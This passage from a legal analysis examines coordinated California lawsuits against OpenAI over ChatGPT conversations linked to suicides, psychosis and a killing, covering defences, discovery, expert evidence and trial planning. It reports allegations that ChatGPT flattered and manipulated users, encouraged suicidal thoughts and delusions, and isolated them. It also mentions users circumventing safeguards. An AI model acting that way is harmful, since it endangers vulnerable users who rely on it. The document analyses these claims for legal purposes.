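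OpenAI could instead claim ChatGPT's output as its own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a social media company expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. But Justice Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether the same is true when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. Claiming the output as its own would also make it harder for OpenAI to argue under Section 230 that the words came from someone else.

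If the output is speech, both sides can cite California precedents. OpenAI's strongest precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). A 19-year-old shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his parents sued the singer and his record company. The Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither directed at causing imminent suicide nor likely to cause it. *McCollum* is a published decision, so Schulman must follow it where it applies.

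The plaintiffs can rely on *Weirum v. RKO General*, a 1975 California Supreme Court decision. A Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court rejected the station's First Amendment defence, reasoning that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury merely because someone caused it with words. The judges in *McCollum* distinguished *Weirum* partly because the station had urged listeners to act in real time, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier.

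A chatbot resembles the radio station more than the record in this respect, because ChatGPT responds to one person's latest message. The Shamblins allege that its last exchange with their son continued for hours while he prepared to die. A court could find the output unprotected on such facts, even under the strict test in *McCollum*. The argument is weaker for Allan Brooks, whose conversations concerned a false mathematical theory, because much false speech is protected and nobody was urging him to injure himself.

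The same dispute is before a federal court in Florida, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow argues that OpenAI cannot use free speech to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The distinction between conduct and speech matters because the First Amendment gives OpenAI much less help against allegations that it shortened its safety tests or gave parents no warning than against complaints about particular sentences ChatGPT wrote.

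### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". Social media companies have defeated many suits with this defence. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court read the protection broadly, and Schulman must follow that reading when the harmful words came from someone other than the defendant.

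To claim protection under Section 230, OpenAI has to identify someone else who provided the content of ChatGPT's replies. It could point to the user, whose prompts steer the conversation, or to the people who wrote the text it used to train the model. Neither explanation fits the statute well. Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company that wrote even part of a reply is not protected for it, and ChatGPT composes whole paragraphs. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), the First District of the Court of Appeal held that Facebook could not claim the protection at the pleading stage for its advertising system, because it had allegedly helped to develop the unlawful content.

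*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, predicts that the Section 230 defence is "highly unlikely" to succeed because plaintiffs now focus on design features. The prediction is probably right, but a better reason for it is that ChatGPT's conversations contain few posts written by other people. Gonzalez Rogers rejected several feature-based claims under Section 230, including one about algorithms that promoted addictive use, because they came too close to holding companies liable for publishing other people's posts. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

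The defence might still have some force where ChatGPT repeated a web page it had found for a user, but none of the allegations against OpenAI described above depends on that.

### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's death in whole or in part on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer. It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to ask about self-harm or get around the safeguards. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

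Misuse is a complete defence in California only if the defendant proves that it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it was the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms make it harder to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids conversations about self-harm has evidently foreseen them. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which it could do only because engineers had expected suicidal users and built safeguards for them.

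Getting around a safeguard is a better example of misuse than talking about suicide. If a user repeatedly lied to the chatbot to get an answer it had refused to give, jurors might well blame the user for part of the harm. They would also have to consider how easy the safeguard was to get around and whether ChatGPT had suggested the lie.

The terms are also a weak defence as a contract. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use the terms of a sale to limit its strict liability for injuries. Minors can cancel most contracts in California, which further weakens the terms against the Raine, Lacey and Habib families. Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so she never accepted the terms.

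Comparative fault is the more realistic version of this defence. A jury that finds OpenAI liable can still assign a percentage of the blame to the user, which reduces the award by that percentage, even under strict liability. It can also assign blame to other people. OpenAI's answer refers to messages in which Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). Under a 1986 California law, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship. Since these are often the largest losses in a suit over a teenager's death, blaming others could save OpenAI a lot of money even if it loses.

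### Suicide as a break in causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and a death. California's Court of Appeal qualified this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), holding that a person who carelessly causes a mental illness can be liable for a resulting suicide if the illness produced an impulse the victim could not control. If the victim understood the act and could have resisted, the suicide counts as an independent cause. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even if the victim had some control.

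This test will be easier to meet in some suits than in others. Joseph Ceccanti's widow alleges that he became delusional, which is close to what the court had in mind. Amaurie Lacey's family describes dependence and withdrawal, which do not by themselves show that he had lost control of his actions. A plaintiff can answer that a suicide should not excuse a defendant when the danger of suicide was the reason to take more care. Courts accept that argument for hospitals, whose staff may have to protect suicidal patients from themselves.

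OpenAI will argue that, unlike a hospital, it has no legal duty to prevent a user's suicide. It can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no legal duty to prevent his death. The court was reluctant to impose that duty on people who were not therapists and did not have the person in custody. Schulman must follow *Nally*, which is a serious obstacle to any claim that OpenAI merely failed to step in.

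Most of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT created a danger by isolating people, encouraging their suicidal thoughts or making them ill. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to create a danger, whether or not they have a special relationship with the person at risk. In the death suits, whether ChatGPT created a danger or only failed to prevent one may therefore matter more than whether it is a "product". A plaintiff who can show only that ChatGPT responded poorly to a crisis that began elsewhere has a weaker case, because that is a failure to prevent a danger.

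The killing of Suzanne Adams raises a different problem because the immediate cause was her son's crime. In the Florida shooting suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It can make similar arguments against First County Bank. *Weirum* also helps the bank here, because the station was liable to the dead driver's family even though he was not taking part in the radio contest.

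OpenAI may also cite a recent California appeal court decision that refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Like Adams, the districts were not the users, but a school district's loss is mostly the cost of dealing with pupils' problems. Courts have always been more willing to compensate for a bystander's death than for an institution's expenses.

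### The criminal law on aiding suicide

Four of the original suits, by the Shamblin, Fox, Lacey and Enneking plaintiffs, rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code. The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI "deliberately" aided, advised or encouraged a suicide. The company's state of mind is difficult to establish because a corporation ordinarily acts through its employees, and nobody has alleged that an employee read Amaurie Lacey's conversations and wanted him to die.

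The plaintiffs could argue that ChatGPT's replies were deliberate, or that OpenAI's managers knew such replies would occur and released the model anyway. The first argument would require a court to attribute intention to software and then to its owner. The second describes recklessness, which does not satisfy the statute. In *McCollum*, the parents also invoked section 401, and the court rejected the claim because the defendants had not intended the young man's suicide or taken part in it.

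The part of the statute that covers advice and encouragement may also be open to a First Amendment challenge. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a nurse who urged strangers online to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, a ruling that does not bind California courts.

The Shamblins avoid the problem of intent by relying on the manslaughter statute, section 192(b), which covers deaths caused without intent to kill, through conduct "without due caution and circumspection". They would need to show gross carelessness, and if they can show that, they can also prove ordinary negligence. The criminal statutes therefore affect the tone of the complaints more than the plaintiffs' chances of winning. In California, negligence per se is a way of proving negligence, not a separate ground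 for suing, so the four families would keep their negligence claims if Schulman rejected the negligence per se theory.

### The claims against Sam Altman

Altman is a defendant in all twelve suits that Murphy coordinated. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also names ten "John Doe" employees and ten "John Doe" investors. California allows plaintiffs to sue unidentified people and add their names later, usually after seeing the company's records.

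Under *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a California Supreme Court decision that binds Schulman, directors and officers such as a chief executive are liable for harmful conduct they personally directed or took part in, but not for a company's wrongs just because they run it. The plaintiffs' main allegation of this kind is that Altman cut short GPT-4o's safety tests by moving up its launch. That would be a personal decision, and the allegation is probably specific enough to survive a demurrer to the negligence claims.

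Strict liability fits Altman less well because it applies to those who make or sell a product, and he did so only through the company. The launch also does little to help the Habib family, who would need to identify a decision Altman made about the model Mathias was using in 2026.

### AB 316 and the argument that the AI acted alone

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It does not limit other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

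AB 316 probably does not apply to the first twelve suits, because the deaths and injuries occurred before it took effect. California presumes that a new law is not retroactive unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and AB 316 contains no such statement. The date of filing does not change this, so the law probably does not apply to Paul Hebert's suit, which he filed in May 2026 over events in 2025. Plaintiffs could reply that AB 316 only regulates what a defendant may argue in court. In *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court applied new rules on the conduct of trials to cases about earlier events. But it excluded rules that change the legal consequences of past behaviour, and removing a defence to liability seems to change those consequences.

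Mathias Habib died in April 2026 after conversations that turned to suicide in late March, so his family has a much stronger claim to the law's protection. OpenAI might still object that it designed the model before January.

The question may matter little in practice, because none of the defences OpenAI is known to have pleaded in the Raine suit is that ChatGPT acted on its own. The closest is the argument that no one can trace a reply to a particular design choice. AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using that as an excuse, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

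### What one ruling would do

If Schulman rejects a defence on a demurrer, the claims continue, and OpenAI can raise the defence again once there is evidence. If he accepts it, he will usually let the plaintiffs amend their complaints. In California, a demurrer fails if any part of the claim it attacks is valid, so he could not easily strike out one design feature at a time, as Gonzalez Rogers did. A separate motion to strike might allow some of this.

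The table shows the likely effect on the original twelve suits if OpenAI wins on each point and the plaintiffs cannot repair their complaints.

| Ruling for OpenAI | Suits that could end | Suits it would narrow | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is not a product | None | All, by removing strict liability | Negligence and unfair competition claims, though plaintiffs may need to reword negligence claims that refer to a defective product |
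| The First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies | Those that depend entirely on what the chatbot wrote | Most others | Claims about testing, parental controls and other conduct apart from the replies |
| Section 230 covers the replies | Much the same as for the First Amendment | Most others | Claims that do not treat OpenAI as the publisher of someone else's words |
| Suicide breaks the chain of causation | None, if the family can prove harm before death | Raine, Shamblin, Fox, Lacey, Enneking and Gray | The five suits by surviving users, and First County Bank's |
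| OpenAI owed no duty to people who never used ChatGPT | First County Bank's, at least in negligence | None | The other eleven |
| Section 401 requires an intent that the plaintiffs cannot show | None | Shamblin, Fox, Lacey and Enneking | Their ordinary negligence claims and all other suits |
| Altman is not personally liable | None | All, by removing one defendant | Claims against the companies |

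A ruling on one family's complaint does not automatically decide another's, but Schulman can ask the other plaintiffs why it should not apply to their suits. On a pure question of law, few will have an answer. Suits that join later will go before the same judge, who will very likely rule the same way.

Plaintiffs from outside California could be an exception. Only two of the users in the first twelve suits, Adam Raine and John Jacquez, are known to have lived in the state, and OpenAI could argue that the law of Texas or Florida should govern a death there. A California judge would then compare the states' laws and consider which state's interests would suffer more if the court ignored its law. First Amendment and Section 230 rulings would be unaffected, because federal law is the same everywhere. But Schulman might have to decide more than once whether ChatGPT is a product.

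## How evidence is gathered in the coordinated cases

Each side holds evidence that the other will need for claims that survive the early legal motions. OpenAI has the test results, internal messages and server logs, while the families have the medical records and, in most cases, the devices. Because one judge controls discovery, he can have the lawyers gather OpenAI's evidence once for all the suits and examine each user's history separately. He can also set up a central depository where all the plaintiffs' lawyers can consult the same documents.

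Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no protective order, data protocol or general discovery schedule in JCCP 5431. Judge Schulman may have signed some, since the press seldom covers agreed orders of this kind. The known orders address discovery only briefly. Judge Murphy temporarily barred discovery motions, and Judge Schulman warned the plaintiffs' lawyers against duplicating work.

### Company witnesses

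In their November 2025 memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court file, the petitioners' lawyers estimated the work needed to prepare the eight original suits for trial. They expected to retrieve terabytes of documents and electronic records and to depose (question under oath before trial) at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses. Because they were arguing that the suits were complex, they had no reason to estimate low. The figures are also imprecise, since the sentence that gives them later refers to "dozens" of experts.

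If the lawyers in each of the eight suits questioned all 20 employees separately, there would be 160 depositions. Across the 33 suits that The San Francisco Focal counted on 1 December, there would be 660. With coordination, the lawyers might need only slightly more than 20.

Both totals are upper bounds, because plaintiffs with the same lawyers would have shared depositions. Without coordination, the first eight suits would more likely have required about 40 depositions, with the petitioners' lawyers and Edelson PC each questioning the same 20 employees. Some plaintiffs would also not need all 20. An employee who tested GPT-4o in 2024, for example, may know nothing about the model Mathias Habib was using in 2026.

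Coordination saves much less work on lay witnesses, who are presumably mostly relatives, friends and doctors, because a friend of Amaurie Lacey would have no evidence to give about Allan Brooks. Twenty-five witnesses for eight suits is about three per user. At that rate, 33 suits would need just over 100.

Under California law, a party normally needs a judge's permission to depose the same person twice in one suit, and Schulman can apply the same principle across all the coordinated suits. The usual seven-hour limit on a deposition does not apply in complex cases, so the co-lead lawyers could question an employee for several days and leave time for other lawyers' questions.

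Sam Altman's deposition may cause more argument. In *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), the Court of Appeal protected senior executives from being questioned about matters they have no special knowledge of, at least until the other side has tried less intrusive methods. The plaintiffs have a good response, because Altman is himself a defendant and they allege that he personally moved up the launch of GPT-4o. Because the cases are coordinated before one judge, the parties need to argue this point only once.

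Schulman doesn't control discovery in the federal suits, so OpenAI's employees may have to testify twice about Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations, once in First County Bank's suit and once in the federal suit by Soelberg's estate.

### What the plaintiffs want from OpenAI

A lawyer writing in National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for safety evaluations, messages about product plans, records of known risks, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. These records would help show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o and whether it had considered a safer design.

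The plaintiffs have already described some of what they hope to find. The seven November suits allege that OpenAI ignored internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to Fortune (2025). The Raines expect to prove that the safety team objected to the launch and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned over it, according to Tech Justice Law Project. The claim about Sutskever may be harder to prove because, although he announced his departure the day after the launch, he wrote at the time that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

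Public evidence of warnings is better for the April 2025 update. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other tests and users' reactions looked good. The testers' messages would help plaintiffs harmed after the update show that the company knew about the problem. The Raines need evidence of earlier warnings, because Adam died two weeks before the update.

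The model is also evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert who wants to test it as a particular user encountered it needs the company to supply the right version, with the hidden instructions and memory settings in use at the time. A protocol for electronic data normally covers file formats, search terms and whose mailboxes the company must search. In these cases, it should also require OpenAI to preserve each relevant version of the model.

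The plaintiffs will also want records of later safety changes, though they can use them only for some claims. California bars plaintiffs from using precautions a defendant took afterwards to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this ban does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, jurors could treat the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

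### What OpenAI wants from each family

OpenAI will want the user's medical and psychiatric records, phone and computer, and messages to friends and relatives so it can look for other causes of the crisis. Coordination can standardise the requests, but each case will still need its own because this evidence differs for each user.

Judges often use fact sheets, standard questionnaires that replace separately drafted questions in each suit. *Pretrial Order No. 10* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) requires them from both sides in the federal litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers. Schulman oversees the state counterpart, so he will know the method well. In JCCP 5431, plaintiffs might have to list the user's account names, diagnoses, medicines and doctors. OpenAI might have to state which models the user had, what the memory feature stored, and whether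 its monitoring systems flagged anything.

OpenAI's records matter because a downloaded chat history doesn't show everything that happened on the company's servers. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but only OpenAI has the records of what it did about such flags.

People who sue over a mental injury and families who sue over a death give up the confidentiality of treatment relevant to that injury or death. The California Supreme Court held in *Britt v. Superior Court* (1978) that the rest of a plaintiff's medical history stays private. That limit protects these plaintiffs less than it would protect someone suing over a broken leg, because psychiatric notes from years earlier may well be relevant to a suicide or psychosis.

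This evidence is slow to collect when it is outside California. A California subpoena cannot compel a doctor in Georgia or Ontario to testify, so the lawyers need help from a court there. The San Francisco Focal reports that in the Habib suit, Lebanese police began investigating Mathias's devices after his death, and that the family had no information from them for three months. If the police still have the devices, the lawyers may also need their cooperation.

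#### The memorial service request

The best-known dispute concerns Adam Raine's memorial service. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family for all documents about such events, including "any videos or photographs taken, or eulogies given", along with guestbooks and attendee lists. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment", according to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*.

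OpenAI's request for a list of mourners, eulogies and photographs probably had some relevance under California's broad discovery rules. The list would identify people who knew Adam, and OpenAI has relied on messages in which he said people he trusted had ignored him. But a judge must limit discovery when the burden or intrusion clearly outweighs the likely benefit. OpenAI could have identified most of the useful witnesses by asking the parents to name his close friends, teachers and doctors, without requesting the eulogies and photographs.

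OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to seek only information relevant to the case. A request can be relevant and still too intrusive, so this promise does not settle the dispute, and there is no report of a ruling on it.

The request also shows that the petitioners' lawyers were wrong to write on 14 November that discovery "has not begun in any of these cases". OpenAI had sent the Raines a demand for documents at least three weeks earlier. The lawyers had left the Raine suit by then and may not have known. Their statement was probably true of the other seven suits, which were eight days old. In California, a plaintiff must normally wait ten days after serving the summons to demand documents, but a defendant can do so at once.

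### Chat logs and protective orders

A protective order limits who may see the material the parties exchange and how they may use it. The agreed order in the California social media litigation, available on Trellis, covers suits already in the proceeding, those that join later and those that a judge sends back to their home courts. A similar order here would let a new family's lawyers read OpenAI's documents without negotiating new terms, and would keep those documents confidential if the family's suit later went back to Los Angeles.

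The social media order also defines "competitive decision-making", a term that such orders generally use to keep a company's secrets from people who advise its rivals. In JCCP 5431, OpenAI could object on this ground to showing its records to many of the people best qualified to explain how it trained GPT-4o, because they work for other AI companies or consult for them.

A protective order does not by itself keep a document secret once a party files it to support or oppose a motion on the merits. Under California's court rules, the judge must find an overriding interest in secrecy before sealing it and must seal no more than necessary. OpenAI wrote that it had filed Adam Raine's sealed chat transcripts because the family had quoted them selectively. By 17 December 2025 the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI wrote that it would follow the court's decision.

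A federal judge in California has since ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December. The judge rejected OpenAI's request for confidentiality and ordered most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The ruling doesn't bind Schulman. It also concerned a mass killing, and the public has a stronger interest in a mass killer's conversations than in the private conversations of someone who harmed nobody else.

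First County Bank, by contrast, says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify withholding Soelberg's full chat history, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. That would be a weak reason now that the bank has sued, because private parties cannot exempt evidence from discovery by contract, and a protective order could address any legitimate need for confidentiality.

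#### Other users' conversations

The plaintiffs may also ask for other people's chats, to find out how often GPT-4o encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has fought a similar request in New York, where The New York Times and others are suing it over copyright. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever ordered, and that the users had no stake in the case. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

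The plaintiffs here could ask for a much smaller sample, but it would be more sensitive because conversations about suicide or psychosis are full of personal details, and removing a name may not conceal who wrote them. Schulman could allow a few experts to analyse the sample on OpenAI's own computers. If the plaintiffs wanted to contact users who had complained to OpenAI, he could require the company to write to those users first. In *Pioneer Electronics v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court approved a similar notice, which let customers who had complained about a DVD player opt out of having their details disclosed.

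The copyright suits may also have preserved evidence for the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* recounts that the New York court had earlier required OpenAI to keep conversations, including ones that users had deleted. That requirement lasted from May to September 2025, which covers much of Brooks's delusion and the last months of Soelberg's life. Any messages they deleted during that period may still exist.

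### Expert evidence under Sargon

The petitioners' lawyers were probably right to expect challenges to both sides' experts. California judges screen expert testimony under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, a small dental implant maker sued the university over a failed clinical study. Its expert estimated lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion, although the company's net profit in its best year had been about $100,000. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded the expert's opinion.

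Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes an expert's opinion if it rests on material that experts cannot reasonably rely on, if that material does not support the expert's reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge does not decide which side's expert is right, so the jury hears an opinion that the studies logically support even when other experts disagree.

#### Whether chatbots can cause such harm

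The plaintiffs' experts must first show general causation, meaning that a chatbot's replies can cause the kind of injury alleged. Few psychiatrists would deny that isolation and encouragement can affect a suicidal person, so the argument in the suicide cases will mostly be about what happened to each user. It will be harder to show scientifically that conversation can bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

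The petitioners' lawyers wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but the articles they cited offer little support. Most are about chatbots and mental health in general. One is a 2021 review of brain imaging in schizophrenia, published the year before ChatGPT's launch. A request for coordination does not have to prove causation, but an expert who relied on these articles alone would be unlikely to pass the *Sargon* test.

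Published figures on distressed users do not show whether ChatGPT raised their risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many people in a group that large would have been ill without ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT raised the risk, an expert would have to compare users with similar people who did not use it or used it less.

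The size of any increase in risk also matters. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people normally develop psychosis in a year, but 20 in 100,000 otherwise similar heavy users of a chatbot do. The relative risk (RR) is then 2, and half of the 20 would have become ill without the chatbot. In general, the probability that the chatbot caused a given case is 1 − 1/RR. A plaintiff who has only statistics, and must prove causation to be more likely than not, therefore needs a relative risk above 2.

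The evidence on dependence is somewhat better. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which heavier users of ChatGPT reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. The study may be most useful to the plaintiffs as evidence of what OpenAI knew, since it came out weeks before most of the alleged injuries.

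#### Whether ChatGPT harmed this user

An expert must then show specific causation, meaning that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in what happened to a particular person. Doctors usually list the plausible causes and use the patient's history to judge which ones were responsible. They don't have to rule out every alternative. In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), the Court of Appeal accepted an expert's opinion that a drug had caused a man's bladder cancer, although the expert had not ruled out all other possible causes.

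Chat logs could make this analysis unusually detailed. Experts can see when a belief first appeared, who suggested it, and whether it grew stronger after the chatbot agreed. Brooks's case is promising for this kind of analysis because he dates his delusion to a question about pi and abandoned the belief after another chatbot contradicted him. John Jacquez says he had been stable for years before his relapse. But someone already becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more and ask it stranger questions, so the order of events in a log does not prove that the conversations caused the illness.

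Computer scientists will have to address what a safer ChatGPT would have done. Because a model can give different answers to the same message, an expert might submit a user's last messages hundreds of times to both GPT-4o and a modified version, then compare how often each ends the conversation. This would be good evidence about the design, but not about how the user would have responded, which is a question for a psychiatrist.

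OpenAI's experts face the same screening. A psychiatrist who testifies that Adam Raine would have died anyway must support that opinion with evidence from Raine's life.

One ruling on general causation could decide many suits at once. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the plaintiffs had only one expert to testify that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. The trial judge excluded the testimony, refused to let them find a replacement and gave judgment for the manufacturers. The First District, which also reviews JCCP 5431, upheld the decision. The ChatGPT plaintiffs would run a similar risk if their co-lead lawyers relied on a single psychiatrist.

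### Delay and loss of control

Coordination has probably delayed the Raines' suit the most, because discovery in it had begun before Murphy's stay. By December 2026 the suit was more than 15 months old. The Raines may eventually get more evidence than they could have afforded to collect alone, but in the meantime employees can leave OpenAI and forget details of what they did in 2024.

Plaintiffs who need different evidence from the rest also lose some control. First County Bank might want to question employees who dealt with Microsoft, which most other plaintiffs have no reason to do. Its lawyer can ask the co-leads and, if they decline, ask Schulman for an additional deposition. The Habibs may have to do the same if OpenAI's safety staff have testified only about GPT-4o by the time their suit needs evidence about later models.

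## How trials, appeals and settlements work after coordination

As far as public reports show, Judge Schulman had not set a trial date, decided the order of trials or chosen bellwether cases in JCCP 5431 by early December 2026, though he may have set dates in an order that the press did not cover. A bellwether trial is an early trial of one suit that the judge and lawyers use to gauge how similar suits may fare. After Schulman's planning hearing in July, Swift wrote that the litigation "could stretch over the course of years".

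There is no sign that the Raines had a trial date before coordination or had asked for priority, and they would have had no right to it. Section 36 of the Code of Civil Procedure guarantees an early trial mainly to parties over 70 in poor health and to injured or bereaved children under 14, and leaves most other requests to the judge. Coordination weakens even that guarantee. In *Isaak v. Superior Court* (2022), elderly plaintiffs who blamed the weedkiller paraquat for their Parkinson's disease asked for early trials, and the First District Court of Appeal held that the judge running the coordinated suits could refuse. The petitioners' lawyers cite *Isaak* in their San Francisco Superior Court memorandum only as an example of coordinated suits against several manufacturers.

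A California plaintiff must normally bring a suit to trial within five years of filing it, or the judge must dismiss it. Time when a stay halts the suit does not count toward the five years, so the Raines' deadline cannot fall before August 2030.

### Ways of trying the suits

Schulman can try one suit at a time, which is the simplest course. The jury hears about one person's conversations, medical history and life, along with evidence about OpenAI that later juries will also hear. If each trial took six weeks, 33 in a row would last almost four years.

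Rule 3.541 of the California Rules of Court also lets the judge try a single issue separately when this might speed up any of the suits. An obvious candidate is whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. A federal judge in Ohio held a similar trial in 1985 over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that families blamed for birth defects. He asked the jury only whether the drug caused such defects, and kept children with visible deformities out of the courtroom. The jury answered no, which ended more than 800 suits. A trial like this in JCCP 5431 would be quick, but the jurors would hear from psychiatrists and statisticians and might never read Allan Brooks's conversations, which are probably his best evidence.

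The judge can also have one jury hear several plaintiffs' cases. In 2026, Judge Kuhl combined the cases of two minors, S.J. and K.D.B., for trial in the social media addiction litigation in Los Angeles. A lawyer for Meta called them "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. The companies argued that the minors' different habits, mental health histories and injuries could confuse jurors, but Kuhl rejected that argument, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026).

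The Raine and Lacey suits would fit well in a joint trial, since both concern teenagers who died by suicide. OpenAI's engineers would testify once instead of twice. But the company could fairly object that jurors who hear about two teenagers' deaths may conclude that ChatGPT must have caused both, even if the evidence in each case would seem weak on its own.

Schulman does not have to conduct every trial. Under rule 3.543, he can transfer a suit, or a separable part of one, to another court for a specific purpose such as trial, even if no one requests it. For the Shamblins, this may be an easier way to get a Los Angeles trial than returning to their home court under rule 3.542, which requires changed circumstances if a party objects, though a judge might accept that circumstances have changed once the common discovery is finished. Several judges could then hold trials at the same time.

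### What one verdict decides

Every plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and jurors in a joint trial answer separate questions about each one, so they could award one family millions of dollars and another nothing.

If OpenAI wins the first trial, the next family can still go to trial on the same allegations, even with the same lead lawyers. People do not lose a claim because of a trial they were not a party to. They can agree in advance to accept the result of another plaintiff's trial, or take part in a trial of a common issue, as the Bendectin plaintiffs did. But Schulman cannot impose the first verdict on the other plaintiffs.

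OpenAI is in a different position because it will be a party to every trial. In *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), the California Supreme Court allowed people who were not parties to an earlier suit to use its findings against someone who was. If OpenAI lost a trial over GPT-4o's design, a later plaintiff could therefore argue that the company had already had its chance to defend that design.

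That argument would work only if the first judgment survived any appeal and the first jury had decided exactly the same question. A finding that GPT-4o handled a suicidal 16-year-old badly in the spring of 2025 would not establish that it was defective when it encouraged a man's theory of numbers that May. Even then, a judge could refuse on grounds of fairness, for instance if other juries had disagreed. New juries will probably decide most questions afresh, but the risk that they won't gives OpenAI another reason to appeal a loss, or to settle while the appeal is pending.

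OpenAI also risks paying punitive damages more than once for the same conduct, because each jury can award them if it finds clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. In the death suits, the family can obtain them only through the survival action. OpenAI may tell later juries what earlier ones have already made it pay.

### How bellwethers are chosen, and how the choice can mislead

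A first verdict doesn't bind other plaintiffs, so its main value is in showing lawyers which witnesses jurors believe, which arguments fail and roughly what an injury is worth. How much they learn depends on which suit is tried first.

Judges usually start with a small pool of suits. Each side may nominate some, or the judge may draw them at random. The lawyers complete discovery only in those suits, and the judge then chooses which to try, often after each side has ranked or struck out candidates. In the social media litigation, eight suits in a newer pool are going through this process for a trial in August 2027. The plaintiffs wanted to narrow the pool before paying for expert reports, but Kuhl agreed with the companies that the reports should come first, according to the Daily Journal. This order costs more, since some reports will cover suits that never reach a jury, but it gives the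 lawyers a better basis for comparing the suits.

According to the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 10 Pretrial Schedule and Bellwether Selection*, the judge in the parallel federal litigation planned to discuss the order of trials on 27 June 2025, nearly three weeks before the hearing on summary judgment and expert evidence. Discussing the order early lets the lawyers start preparing sooner, but a case scheduled for an early trial may be thrown out after the hearing.

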